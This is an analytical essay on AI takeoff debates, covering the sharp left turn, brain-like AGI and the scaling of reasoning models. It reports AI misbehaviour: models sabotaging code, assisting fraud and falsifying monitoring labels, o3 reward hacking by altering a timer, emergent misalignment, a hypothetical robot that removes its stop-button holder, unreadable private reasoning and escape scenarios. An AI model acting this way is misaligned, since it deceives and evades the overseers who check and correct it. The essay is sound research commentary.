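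Byrnes is right that a good record with one kind of improvement doesn't guarantee a good record with another. But his answer depends on a fairly clear line between the two kinds, and there may not be one. Developers could add open-ended learning a piece at a time, starting with notes that a model keeps between tasks. They would then see weak versions first, and the reader's point about fixing problems as they appear would apply to those. Byrnes's forecast allows for this. He bet that the transition would be more gradual than a single training run and suggested it might last a couple of years, though he expected people to waste the time.

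Byrnes also doubts that the LLM training methods in use when he wrote could produce open-ended learning. If he is wrong, experience with LLMs will be better evidence about the sharp left turn than he thinks.

### What each side would accept as evidence

Soares said in 2022 that he might change his mind if a technical understanding of intelligence undermined his model, or if AI passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. He didn't specify the levels and only hoped he would recognize them. AI has since become much more capable, but nobody can tell from his post whether it has passed one. He admitted that his view was inconvenient because he expected little further warning before the turn, so people who were skeptical in 2022 would probably stay skeptical until it was too late.

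A reader asked whether he would reconsider if the ability to learn from context turned out to improve smoothly as models grew. Under Krakovna's division, that would be evidence against an abrupt change, but it wouldn't show that alignment was keeping up with capabilities.

Pope's proposal was more useful because researchers could start on it at once. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and suggested picking one of each at random to test whether the advance made the technique less effective. He expected some interference among the 88 possible pairs, but thought ordinary engineering could fix it, except in interpretability, the study of a network's inner workings, which might need new methods for each new design. Soares also expected problems with interpretability, since an AI might suddenly develop concepts that researchers couldn't read with their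 tools.

One critic replied that the advances on Pope's list were small and that the worry was about large ones. Outcome-based reinforcement learning has since been a large advance, and developers did not have to start again on alignment. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its reasoning model R1 heavily for correct answers and then trained it further to make it usable. This fits Pope's forecast, although Byrnes thought reasoning models were less purely trained to predict text and follow instructions than earlier models.

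Recent models are still far from fully aligned. In 2026 Anthropic published four case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used for monitoring AI. To support Soares's argument, researchers would also need to show that such faults get worse as abilities generalize further, and these case studies can't establish that.

Another finding from 2025 is harder to assign to either side. Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports that keeping the bad behavior narrow is harder than letting it spread. Pessimists can point out how easily a little extra training upset a model's good behavior. Optimists can reply that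 the model seems to treat good and bad conduct as general traits, so good conduct might spread just as widely.

In a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, discussed the possibility that both bad and good behavior could generalize from training. In one experiment, training data that looked harmless led a model to identify as Hitler. Developers often train cheaper models on text from more expensive ones, and unwanted traits might survive in that text even after they remove the obviously bad examples.

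AI companies now study the question directly. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) tests how well safety training generalizes. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examines whether models trained on stories about malicious AI learn to act like the AI in the stories. If they do, their values depend heavily on the data people choose, as Pope argued.

None of these studies tests what Soares and Byrnes fear most, because in all of them the models changed when people trained them. The Olympiad results of July 2025 come a little closer, because OpenAI's model had no proof-checking software and had to judge for itself whether its reasoning was sound. Byrnes had acknowledged that chatbots had some of this judgment. But the contest didn't test whether the model could return months later to what it had worked out and build on it.

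A better test would let an AI agent learn from its own work for months, without its developers altering its network, and compare its behavior before and after. If it kept behaving well as it learned to do things nobody had taught it, that would count against both men's views, especially if the new abilities were large. If its behavior got worse, gradual progress would be much less reassuring.

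## Are language models a different kind of AI from the one fast takeoff concerns?

Byrnes expects a fast takeoff from brain-like AGI, which he regards as a separate technology from LLMs, so he doesn't see the steady improvement of LLMs as a reason to expect a gradual takeoff. If he is right, people who gave up on fast takeoff after watching ChatGPT improve drew their conclusion from a different technology. His argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025) depends on whether a much better way of learning exists, and on how quickly it would go from obscurity to superintelligence once somebody found it.

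### The human cortex as proof that something better exists

The cortex is the folded outer layer of the brain. Byrnes describes it as about 100 million repetitions of one small unit, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He thinks the whole cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts with no built-in knowledge.

Byrnes has a more general version of the argument for readers who doubt that the cortex is so uniform. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the human genome, which is rather small, and evolution changed them little between chimpanzees and people. With that design, people went on to invent farming, computers and rockets, which have little to do with life on the African savanna. So some learning method can do all this, and Byrnes thinks LLMs don't have it.

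Nobody knows how the cortex works. Byrnes says the dozens of theories about what its layers do contradict one another, and that the simulations built on them are toy models. If one of the theories were complete, a programmer could turn it into software that founds companies and invents new sciences. He concludes that a powerful algorithm remains undiscovered, even though researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars looking for it.

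He also thinks people who expect superintelligence from LLMs underestimate it. They expect AI to take over the work of adapting AI to each new job, whereas he expects that work to disappear. Someone who takes up industrial design doesn't need a new kind of brain, and he thinks future AI won't need a new kind of training either. In the comments, he gave the example of running a restaurant. To prepare an LLM for this, a developer would collect emails and files from successful restaurant owners, or build a simulated restaurant for the model to practice in. People can learn to run a restaurant without doing either.

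Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replied that this difference wouldn't affect the speed of takeoff much if AI could do such projects quickly and cheaply. Byrnes agreed that this would follow, but he doubts that the projects will always be quick or cheap, or that the necessary data will always exist.

Other readers questioned whether the cortex is that different from an LLM. One quoted Beren Millidge, who has a background in neuroscience, as saying that machine learning models "have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The same reader noted that several rival designs now match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that they share a limit and that most gains come from scale. Another reader answered that this limit might apply to the whole approach, which is roughly what Byrnes believes.

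The human brain proves that a physical system can learn this way from far less data than an LLM needs. But a fast takeoff requires the method to be simple enough for a small team to complete in one go, and the brain doesn't prove that.

### Why Byrnes sees a ceiling on imitation

Byrnes thinks the power of LLMs comes almost entirely from imitation learning. A model that sees people write X in situation Y starts to write X in situation Y. People don't learn like that. When Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she notices and says "huh?" She would learn less if she automatically repeated him.

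LLMs gain impressive abilities quickly because their training text already contains the results of human thinking. But Byrnes expects those abilities to level off around existing human knowledge, and he thinks nobody knows how to take LLMs far beyond it. If people were like current AI, he wrote, angels would have to step in repeatedly to assign tasks and keep big projects on course.

He cites the origin of languages as a clue. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they created Nicaraguan Sign Language. But an LLM that had never seen a grammatical sentence would not start producing them.

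One reader objected that neural networks had invented something like a language. In a 2017 experiment, Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel put untrained networks into a shared simulated world, where they developed signals that people could interpret. This is good evidence that neural networks can invent a language, but it is a weaker objection to Byrnes's argument, because those networks were learning to achieve goals together and had no human text to predict. Byrnes also expects the next kind of AI to learn by pursuing goals.

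How firm the ceiling is depends largely on what outcome-based reinforcement learning adds to an LLM, and Byrnes thinks it adds little compared with imitation.

### From obscurity to superintelligence

An AI that doesn't imitate humans has to reach human-level understanding by itself. Byrnes compares it to DeepMind's AlphaZero, which needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human player and very little more to go far beyond it. He expects brain-like AGI to follow the same course, because anything that could stop it from reaching superintelligence would also have stopped it from becoming useful.

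His estimate of thirty person-years of research or less is counted from when the new method first does something impressive that is clearly on the way to AGI, such as helping with AI research or opening up a big new market. By comparison, he says that in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which LLMs lead to superintelligence, people and AI systems put millions of person-years into the same progress.

He expects the crossing to take between zero and two years of calendar time. The low end is possible because a single training run might pass both points, perhaps in the same week. He thinks training from scratch to adult human level would take a couple of weeks, since researchers would have learned to speed up and divide the work while the method was still obscure.

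Byrnes also expects training to need about a thousandth of the computing power that companies were using for LLMs in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so a thousandth is about 2 × 10²². Greenblatt estimated that a human brain does perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and that renting that much computation would cost roughly $200,000. At that rate, Byrnes's figure would cost about $13,000. One gaming chip might need many months, so Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten data-center chips, which is still far too few for a government to track.

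Byrnes's scenario doesn't require AI to improve itself. In Bostrom's terms, people who expect LLMs to take off quickly usually think that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving AI, is high and rising, but that AI will add optimization power even faster. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low after the switch to a new method, so ordinary researchers will make very fast progress without AI's help. Once they have one human-level AI, they can speed it up, make a million copies and let the copies share what they learn. He compares the result to an army of sped-up, telepathic clones of John von Neumann.

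Byrnes departs here from Yudkowsky, who has always stressed how good AI would be at AI research. Byrnes thinks an AI gets that good through a general competence that extends to every other field, so by the time it can do excellent research on itself, the dangerous transition has already happened. Recursive self-improvement might follow, but it would only shorten an already short period.

His scenario is still much like Yudkowsky's, in which a superintelligence escapes onto the internet in a world otherwise a lot like today's. He doubts that anyone would release an early version, because a team with an unfinished system would have many easy improvements to make and little need for revenue to pay for chips. He thinks tens of thousands of groups could train such an AI once the method was public, but he still expects a localized takeoff, because the gap between one version and the next is so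 large that a lead of a few months would be enough.

Evidence from Go supports both sides. Greenblatt found that AlphaGo Zero, a close relative of AlphaZero, rose from around the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run. But he noted that progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, and he estimated that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times more computing power. He also pointed out that chess and Go programs took many years to cross the human range, and that some that relied on human games and rules of thumb were not much worse than people.

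Byrnes answered that LLMs might be like those older Go programs, and brain-like AGI like AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt replied that in that case LLMs would first automate a large share of human work. The new method would then overtake the best people over a year or two using vast computing power, which is very different from a brain in a box in a basement.

The comparison with AlphaZero has another weakness. Every game of Go ends in a clear win or loss that a program can learn from, and Byrnes himself has stressed that law and business provide no such signal. People manage without one, so a brain-like AI might too, but AlphaZero is no evidence that it could do so quickly.

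### Why has nobody found it yet?

Byrnes considers this a typical Christiano objection and partly accepts it. He agrees that technologies with enormous profit potential rarely appear in a sudden breakthrough that could have come many years earlier, but he lists a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a redesigned baseball bat from 2025. Suitcases and bats are weak precedents, since nobody was spending billions of dollars on improving them.

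His example from mathematics is better. The Riemann hypothesis has carried a million-dollar prize and the promise of lasting fame for years, but nobody has proved it. A proof may still turn out to be short and elegant, so a simple idea can go undiscovered for a long time even when many clever people are looking for it. A proof differs from a technology, though, because half a proof is worth nothing, while Christiano argues that half-finished AI is usually worth something.

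Byrnes gave another answer in an early 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. Shapira compared LLMs to airplanes and the next kind of AI to rockets. Byrnes liked the comparison and added that someone who invents a heat tile for spacecraft hasn't improved airplanes and has nothing else to sell. He thinks researchers are now publishing the equivalent of heat tiles, and that the industry ignores this work because it doesn't improve LLMs.

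This explains how a valuable technology could look worthless until late in its development. But it also means outsiders can't tell promising research from research that will never work, so the lack of impressive results isn't evidence in his favor.

A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* asked why anyone who thinks LLMs will stall should expect a replacement within ten years, when neuroscientists have been looking for the brain's algorithm for so long. Greenblatt suggested one reason is that computing power on the scale of a human lifetime has only just become affordable. He expected its cost to fall from $200,000 to about $30,000 within five years, which would let many more people run experiments at the relevant size. He put the chance of AGI within a decade at about 20 percent even if LLMs stalled. Byrnes said the new method would take "probably 5 to 25 years" to appear, but that nobody knows.

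Others have pointed out that AI companies are mostly content to make LLMs bigger while that works. If it stopped working, they would all start searching for a new method at once, using their existing data centers and thousands of researchers. That would make a discovery more likely, but less likely to come from a small team working alone.

### Would it arrive separately from LLMs?

Three further objections concern what LLMs would do in the meantime. The most common is that they will become superintelligent before any rival kind of AI is developed. Byrnes replied that LLMs will never become superintelligent, whatever data, further training or supporting software developers add. He declined to argue for this in *Foom & Doom 1*, saying that everyone would find out soon enough. Greenblatt thought that if AGI came before 2035, LLMs were about 65 percent likely to be the main route to fully automated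 AI research. He was much less sure that scaling them up would produce superintelligence.

Some people reply that a new method would still be machine learning, so it would behave much like existing machine learning. Byrnes answers that learning algorithms differ a lot. A 2020 study found that performance improves with computing power along different curves for transformers and for an older kind of network, and he expects a brain-like algorithm to have a different curve again. So trends from LLMs needn't apply to a new method, but its curve could also be shallow.

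The remaining objection is that LLM agents will discover the new method, which would make it one more step in a continuous process of AI improving AI. Byrnes expects LLMs to help with the search the way programming libraries and Google do. He added that he wouldn't much care if LLMs made the discovery on their own, since he is concerned about the world after it.

That second answer concedes more than he seems to think. LLMs that could invent a new kind of AI by themselves would be as good as top human researchers, and their owners would use them for everything else too. A sharp jump might still follow, but the world would no longer be much like today's, so his picture of an unprepared world depends on LLMs staying limited.

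Greenblatt objected that early versions of a new method would be inefficient, so companies would combine them with LLMs, or train them on huge amounts of human text, to get useful results sooner. People don't learn from text on that scale, but he thought they would probably perform better if they could. He expected somebody to automate big parts of AI research, using a cruder version of the method and a much larger cluster, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

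Byrnes doubted that the mixture would help. He thought that forced imitation would hinder understanding, and that LLM developers already know about the brain's other useful tricks.

He also challenged gradualists to name an obstacle that would let AI built with the new method do impressive work but keep it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of research. Greenblatt suggested efficiency. The first version might need a thousand times more computation than a human lifetime to match a top expert, and reducing that could take years. Byrnes later looked into how LLMs had become more efficient. In a note added in July 2026, he argued that the long series of improvements came mostly from LLMs' reliance on data and computing power, which brain-like AGI wouldn't share.

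Another commenter thought the brain might rely on about twenty separate innovations. Since evolution works by small steps and keeps only what helps, the commenter argued, each innovation should have been useful on its own, and AI researchers might find them one at a time. A defender of Byrnes replied by comparing the brain to a steam engine. Inventors developed the steam engine through a series of cruder working machines, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

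Byrnes replied that an AI with only some of the pieces wouldn't do anything that LLMs can't already do, so it wouldn't yet count as impressive. This makes his estimated interval short partly by definition. As LLMs improve, a new method has to be better before anyone notices it, which leaves less distance to superintelligence. A short interval measured that way could follow ten years of slow progress that nobody outside the field noticed.

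### Yudkowsky's argument that prediction has no human ceiling

Yudkowsky does not share Byrnes's low opinion of what text prediction can achieve. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, published in April 2023, he asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of everything on the internet. He then asks whether this task could require more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of the text had.

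Yudkowsky argued that learning to predict human text doesn't limit a network to human ability. One of his examples was a list that gives the product of two prime numbers followed by the two primes. The list's author could pick 3 and 5, multiply them and write "15, 3, 5". A network reading from left to right sees the 15 first and has to work out the factors. That is easy for 15, but nobody knows how to do it in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer when the primes have several hundred digits each. Training penalizes the network for every digit it fails to predict, so a network that learned to factor would score better than one that was only as clever as the list's author. Yudkowsky called it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human.

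One reader of Yudkowsky's argument agreed that nothing in the prediction task limits a network to human intelligence, but thought other steps were confused. Another said Yudkowsky had shown only that the training task is prediction, which doesn't settle what kind of thing the trained network is. The second reader also objected that being human has no fixed upper limit either, so Yudkowsky had shown that a human couldn't do the network's task perfectly, but not that the task is harder than being human.

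Byrnes could accept the point about prime numbers and still expect a ceiling in practice, because a task with no upper limit doesn't guarantee that the network will reach any particular level of ability. To factor huge numbers, the network would have to find a method that no mathematician has found, and this would improve its predictions on only a tiny fraction of the text, while learning ordinary facts and turns of phrase improves them throughout. A superb predictor would also continue a mediocre essay with more mediocre sentences, so any superhuman ability it had might not show in its writing. Developers would need some further kind of training to bring that ability out.

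Yudkowsky has campaigned against large LLM training runs on the basis that LLMs could be the AI that takes off, since training on prediction doesn't limit them to human ability. So he can't easily explain the years of gradual progress by saying that LLMs were the wrong technology to watch, and has to claim that they haven't yet reached a threshold. Byrnes's explanation works without a threshold in LLMs, but only if they stop short of replacing researchers.

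### Ruthenis and the limits of known methods

Thane Ruthenis, an independent alignment researcher, holds a position close to Byrnes's but does not base it on the brain. In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) predicted that no known way of improving AI would be enough to reach AGI. He expected progress to continue, but with steeply diminishing returns and on measures less and less related to general intelligence. He thought GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 fit this pattern because they improved only slightly on earlier models.

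He thought LLMs did well on problems that resembled their training data and on problems where the user supplied much of the meaning. He also thought they lacked real agency and lost track of their aim when a solution took many steps of reasoning. He expected somebody, perhaps at a major lab or a startup, to find a different approach eventually, and thought that by default everyone would be dead less than a year after that.

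Ruthenis presented this as his current best guess and said he was still watching for better agents later in 2025. Better agents did arrive, and by early 2026 coding agents could work productively on tasks that would take a person several hours. His remark about losing track now looks wrong, at least for software. His broader prediction is harder to judge because "generally smarter" has no agreed measure. He also avoided saying that the first stage of LLM training would plateau, since he expected some kind of progress to continue. Better test scores alone therefore can't refute *A Bear Case*.

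### What Byrnes said after coding agents improved

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had surprised Shapira, so he invited Byrnes back. Shapira was a career software engineer who now rarely looked at his own code. He said the agent had taken thirty minutes to do a job that would once have taken him a weekend, and that he would pay $20,000 a month for the service, which cost him $200.

Byrnes had not installed a coding agent himself, though he used LLMs for short scripts, and he believed what people told him about the agents. He said he had never had a strong opinion about how far LLMs would go on such tasks, but that if forced to guess beforehand, he supposed he would have been surprised. He used to say that LLMs would plateau, but now thinks this was never the right term, because chess engines keep getting better at chess and haven't plateaued either. He says only that LLMs will never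 match the human brain in some abilities.

For Byrnes, the main difference is still open-ended learning. He asked Shapira to imagine millions of LLMs in a sealed box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore and no new training data. People in roughly that situation went from 3000 BC to a modern economy, and he doesn't think the LLMs would build up knowledge in the same way. A model stores most of its knowledge in its weights, the numbers that training sets. Anything it discovers while working goes into its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. Byrnes thought an LLM might well invent an important new mathematical concept, but couldn't then spend months playing with it and building a field on it.

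He gave a smaller, testable example. He guessed that if he spent a year developing a strange programming language and published none of it, Claude Code would be worse at using it than he was. He explained the Olympiad results similarly, saying that LLMs have seen tens of thousands of published problems and that there are only so many techniques for solving them. He also warned against generalizing from software, because AI companies spend heavily on special training data for it.

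Shapira's best objection was that developers could close the gap by having one process take notes on the AI's work and another retrain the model on those notes every few days. Byrnes replied that the system would need a way to choose which new ideas to keep, because no human examples exist for a field that nobody has invented yet. If it kept whatever led to good results, he thought it would slowly become more ruthless and lose the friendliness it had picked up from imitating people. If it used some other rule, he expected it to get dumber over time.

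He still believes that LLMs can't do this kind of learning at all. But in his reply he allows that they might, in which case an LLM would become the kind of AI he fears. The difference between the two technologies would then depend on how developers train a model, and developers could move from one to the other in small steps.

Byrnes still expected a fast takeoff, with the new method going from almost unknown to "radical superintelligence" in a year or two, or less, without needing recursive self-improvement. He also expected catastrophe or utopia to come before mass unemployment, whereas Shapira now expected LLMs to put many people out of work first.

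### Productivity tools or researchers?

In 2025 Byrnes predicted that LLMs would remain a "mundane productivity enhancer". He put them in the same category as code editors and did not expect them to do research autonomously, as people do. When he polled his followers on X, most said LLMs had already helped programming more than code editors had, though a substantial minority disagreed.

The comparison with editors looks wrong now. Anthropic says Claude writes most of the company's code, which no editor does, and engineers such as Shapira now hand over whole tasks they used to do themselves.

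The claim about autonomous researchers has held up better, though there is little evidence. The share of code that an AI writes doesn't show who decided what to build. METR's NanoGPT experiment is closer to a test, since its agents searched for improvements on their own until their progress roughly stopped. Byrnes would expect that from a system that uses known techniques well but can't build on its own discoveries, but progress would also stall if the agents had used up the easy improvements.

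## Do reasoning models make abrupt takeoff more likely again?

Byrnes's ceiling applies to imitation, but since 2024 developers have also trained language models by rewarding successful results. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published an account of its training. To some people who expected an abrupt takeoff, these models looked like a return to the kind of AI they had feared before ChatGPT. Others thought the models made a gradual takeoff more likely, because reasoning at length is expensive.

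### What o1 and R1 added

Outcome-based reinforcement learning gives a model a single score for a whole attempt, which is often thousands of tokens long. Byrnes told Liron Shapira that models trained this way learn to notice when they are on the wrong track and to try one strategy after another.

DeepSeek tested how little human guidance this takes. To make R1-Zero, it started with a network trained only to predict text and rewarded it for correct answers in a required format, without showing it any worked solutions. During training, the network's score on the AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics exam, rose from about 16 percent to about 70. It also began to write longer reasoning and recheck its steps. Its rewards did not depend on resembling human writing, but it had already read a great deal of human reasoning while learning to predict text, so it did not invent these habits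 from nothing.

Early results for o1 were uneven. *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024) collected several. On Blocksworld, a set of puzzles about stacking blocks in the right order, o1-preview solved 97.8 percent, compared with 57.6 percent for the best earlier language model. On a disguised version of the same puzzles, o1-preview solved 52.8 percent and earlier models solved less than 5 percent. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI, however, o1-preview scored 21.2 percent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, scored 21 percent. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2024), compared working with o1 to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". He thought earlier models had been closer to an incompetent one.

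Much of the improvement came from inference, the computing a trained model does when it answers. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), giving earlier models more computing power per answer helped little, but reinforcement learning made models better at using it.

### Why proponents had always feared this kind of training

Byrnes thinks AI safety researchers were more pessimistic in the 2010s because the famous AI systems of the time used reinforcement learning or planned ahead. People who worked with AlphaZero or DeepMind's Atari-playing systems saw programs that did whatever raised the score.

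Shapira gave a toy example from a presentation by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work. A simulated robot has to push boxes to a finish line while a person nearby holds a stop button. The program searches for the highest-scoring plan, which includes running the person over so that nobody can press the button. The program can find this plan without malice, because it is one of the possible plans and it scores well.

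Yudkowsky and Soares applied this argument to language models in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training an AI to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to act as if it wants things. A model that looks for a way around obstacles solves more problems than one that stops at the first, so training on any subject reinforces persistence. By "want" they mean only the behavior, as in saying that a chess program wants to protect its queen. One of their examples is a 2024 security test in which a fault made a task impossible as designed, but o1 completed it in a way the testers had not intended.

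Outcome-based training could also bring out any superhuman ability a network had acquired by predicting text, because the training rewards correct answers even when the people who wrote that text would have gotten them wrong.

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher who had worked at MIRI, made a related criticism in *o1 is a bad idea* (2024). He thought it was unexpectedly valuable that GPT-4 basically did what it appeared to be doing. When asked for a plan to eliminate cancer, for example, it did not propose eliminating all life. He considered its grasp of human concepts good enough for useful work but too rough to rely on in a determined search for whatever scored highest. He argued that by relying more on reinforcement learning, OpenAI was moving back toward a world where developers have to specify values exactly right.

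Demski also worried that people would lose the ability to read a model's reasoning. Training rewards any pattern of text that leads to better answers, so a model could in principle develop a private language. One reader replied that models that reason out loud might be safer than the alternatives, provided their written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers. Another agreed that readable reasoning would help people notice when alignment had failed, but predicted that companies would give it up because less readable methods would work better. R1-Zero's reasoning gave Demski's worry some support, since it sometimes mixed languages and was hard to read. DeepSeek trained R1 further partly to fix this.

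There is also good evidence that reasoning models exploit flaws in scoring. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR reported that OpenAI's o3 gamed the score in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of AI research tasks. Asked to make a program run faster, for example, o3 altered the timer. On a much larger set of other tasks, it gamed the score less than 1 percent of the time. METR thought the main reason for the difference was that o3 could see the scoring code in the first set.

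These results fit the claim that outcome-based training rewards whatever raises the score. They are weaker evidence for the persistent goals that Yudkowsky and Soares expect, since o3 was trying to pass the test it was given. Byrnes said that AI companies had since learned to limit the damage seen in early models such as o3, but Anthropic's 2026 case studies show that models still misbehave.

Shapira still expects a FOOM, but he said that using Claude Code had changed his view in a slight but significant way. He had expected that even an AI told to make a cup of coffee would be inclined to go to extremes. Instead, companies had built agents that worked for a while, did what he wanted, and stopped to wait for the next instruction. Byrnes thinks the friendliness of current models is no evidence either way about AI that learns mainly from consequences.

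### Is reinforcement learning only a thin layer?

Whether o1 and its successors count as the kind of AI that fast-takeoff proponents originally feared depends on how much of their ability comes from outcome-based training. Byrnes thinks most of it still comes from imitation. Shapira described the rest as a "thin layer" of consequentialism (choosing actions for their results), and Byrnes, whose own word was "sprinkling", agreed.

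Byrnes argues that outcome-based reinforcement learning gives a network less information than text prediction does. Text prediction provides the right answer at every token, while reinforcement learning may provide only the success or failure of a five-minute attempt. So even if a company uses as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for text prediction, he expects the reinforcement learning to change the network much less.

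Byrnes cited a study in which reasoning models rarely found an answer that the original model wouldn't have found in a thousand tries. Picking one attempt out of a thousand takes about ten bits of information, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Text prediction supplies hundreds or thousands of bits, since a random network would essentially never write a correct solution. Other researchers had reproduced some of the gains without reinforcement learning, by sampling differently from the original model. Byrnes warned that these studies came from outside the big companies and might not reflect those companies' best methods.

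Ten bits can matter a great deal on a long task. Suppose a job has twenty steps, and the original model gets each one right half the time. It will finish the job about once in a million tries. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate on each step to 99 percent, it will finish about four times in five. The model may not have learned any new steps, but in practice it can now do a job it couldn't do before. Byrnes may be right about where the ability comes from, even if the thin layer of reinforcement learning accounts for much of what made coding agents useful.

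Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reasoning models still receive a great deal of training on human preferences too. This mixture is one reason to doubt that they are simply a language version of AlphaZero, though Byrnes expects the mixture to become more dangerous as the share of outcome-based training grows.

In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis predicted that outcome-based training would not generalize much beyond fields where answers are easy to check, and that it would not set off a runaway loop of self-improvement in "soft" fields. He expected models to become reliable tools for particular tasks and to fail outside them. He made an exception for mathematics, writing that if language models solved it, he wouldn't know how to estimate the consequences, and the rest of his predictions might be wrong.

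AI has since done better at mathematics than many skeptics expected. After the Olympiad golds of 2025, OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that an unreleased model had settled a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Some skeptics replied that AI's mathematical results so far were laborious constructions built from known pieces, and that experts could understand them without learning new concepts. Mathematics is also one of the easiest fields to check, so even a spectacular result would not refute Ruthenis's claim about soft fields. Business strategy or legal judgment would be a better test. Byrnes thought in early 2026 that LLMs were still not very good writers.

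In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025), a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, described how companies were extending the method. Whole firms now specialize in building practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. Patel asked why anyone who expected humanlike learners soon would be enthusiastic about this, since an AI that could learn on the job as people do would make this preparation pointless. The industry's spending suggests that companies did not yet have such a learner, but it doesn't prove that one is far off, because companies also need products to sell in the meantime.

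### How well does reinforcement learning scale?

OpenAI published two charts with o1, both discussed in Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). One plots the model's AIME score against the computing power OpenAI used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the computing power used to answer, called inference. Ord compared the charts in October 2025. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33 percent to 66, while a hundredfold increase in inference raised it from about 20 percent to 80. The reinforcement learning line was half as steep, so ten times more reinforcement learning improved the score only about as much as three times more inference. A later chart for o3 fit the same pattern, with a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning raising the score from about 26 percent to 88.

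This was still cheap at first because the companies were spending almost nothing on reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning costs 1 percent as much as text prediction, a tenfold increase adds only about 9 percent to the training bill. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 units to 11, making it 5.5 times as large. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached this point. Ord concluded that cheap gains from scaling up reinforcement learning were nearly over, and that most further gains would come from letting models think for longer.

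If he is right, the rapid improvement of 2024 and 2025 was partly a one-time gain from a neglected method, which makes it poor evidence that a runaway was beginning. But his case relies on a few charts with missing numbers, mostly from one company and for one kind of exam. One critic said he shouldn't treat the pattern as a stable law without comparisons at a fixed budget. Researchers could also find more efficient ways to do reinforcement learning, and then the old curves would no longer apply.

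### Would expensive reasoning slow takeoff down?

In a classic takeoff story, training an AI takes a lot of computing power and running it takes little, so the chips that trained a model can run an enormous number of copies as soon as training ends. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* calls this a deployment overhang. It refers to a scenario by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, in which a swarm of human-level AIs overpowers humanity through speed and coordination, without any of them needing to be superintelligent.

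Ord argued in March 2025 that reasoning models could weaken the case for abrupt takeoff. If an AI reaches human level only by using a hundred times as much computing power for each task, its owner can run only 1 percent as many copies. The first such systems might cost more than the people they could replace.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, and one chip can run ten copies of an ordinary AI. Each copy matches one skilled employee hour for hour. The table shows what happens if the AI reaches that level only by reasoning for longer.

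| Computing power per task | Copies the company can run | Cost of each copy per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000,000 | $0.20 |
| 100 times as much | 10,000 | $20 |
| 1,000 times as much | 1,000 | $200 |

In the first case, the company overnight gains a workforce the size of a city's, and can use the profits to rent more chips. In the last case, it gains a thousand employees who cost more than most human ones. Ord thought an expensive start would give safety researchers time to study human-level AI and let its developers show it to world leaders before it transformed society.

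The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because an AI that reached the same level through more training would usually be bigger and cost more to run. By Ord's rule of thumb, a hundredfold increase in inference is worth about 25 times more training, which developers usually get by using a network about five times larger and five times as much data. The larger network costs about five times as much to run, so the company in the example would have 200,000 copies instead of 10,000, a twentyfold difference rather than a hundredfold one.

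Long reasoning would also slow each copy down, but perhaps not enough to matter. In the discussion of *cot scaling implies slower takeoff speeds*, one commenter estimated that a language model produces about 100 tokens a second around the clock, while a person thinks at perhaps one token a second for eight hours a day, which makes the model 300 times faster. Even if it needed a hundred times as many tokens as a person, it would finish in a third of the time. The same commenter doubted that many problems would need more than that, since someone who fails to solve a problem in twenty years will probably not solve it in forty. Another replied that nobody has ever thought about a problem for thousands of years, so human experience is no guide to what that much effort would achieve.

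Giving models more computing power for reasoning might also provide some warning of dangerous abilities. A developer who gives the current model a hundred times its usual computing power gets a rough preview of what the next model will do with much less. Dangerous abilities would then tend to appear first in a few trials that use a lot of computing power, on a model people had already studied. But the preview can miss abilities that come only with a better model. As another commenter pointed out, no amount of extra thinking would make GPT-2 solve AIME problems. Ord noted that many methods of using extra inference seemed to hit a plateau, though OpenAI had shown o3 using 10,000 times as much computing power as its smallest reasoning model.

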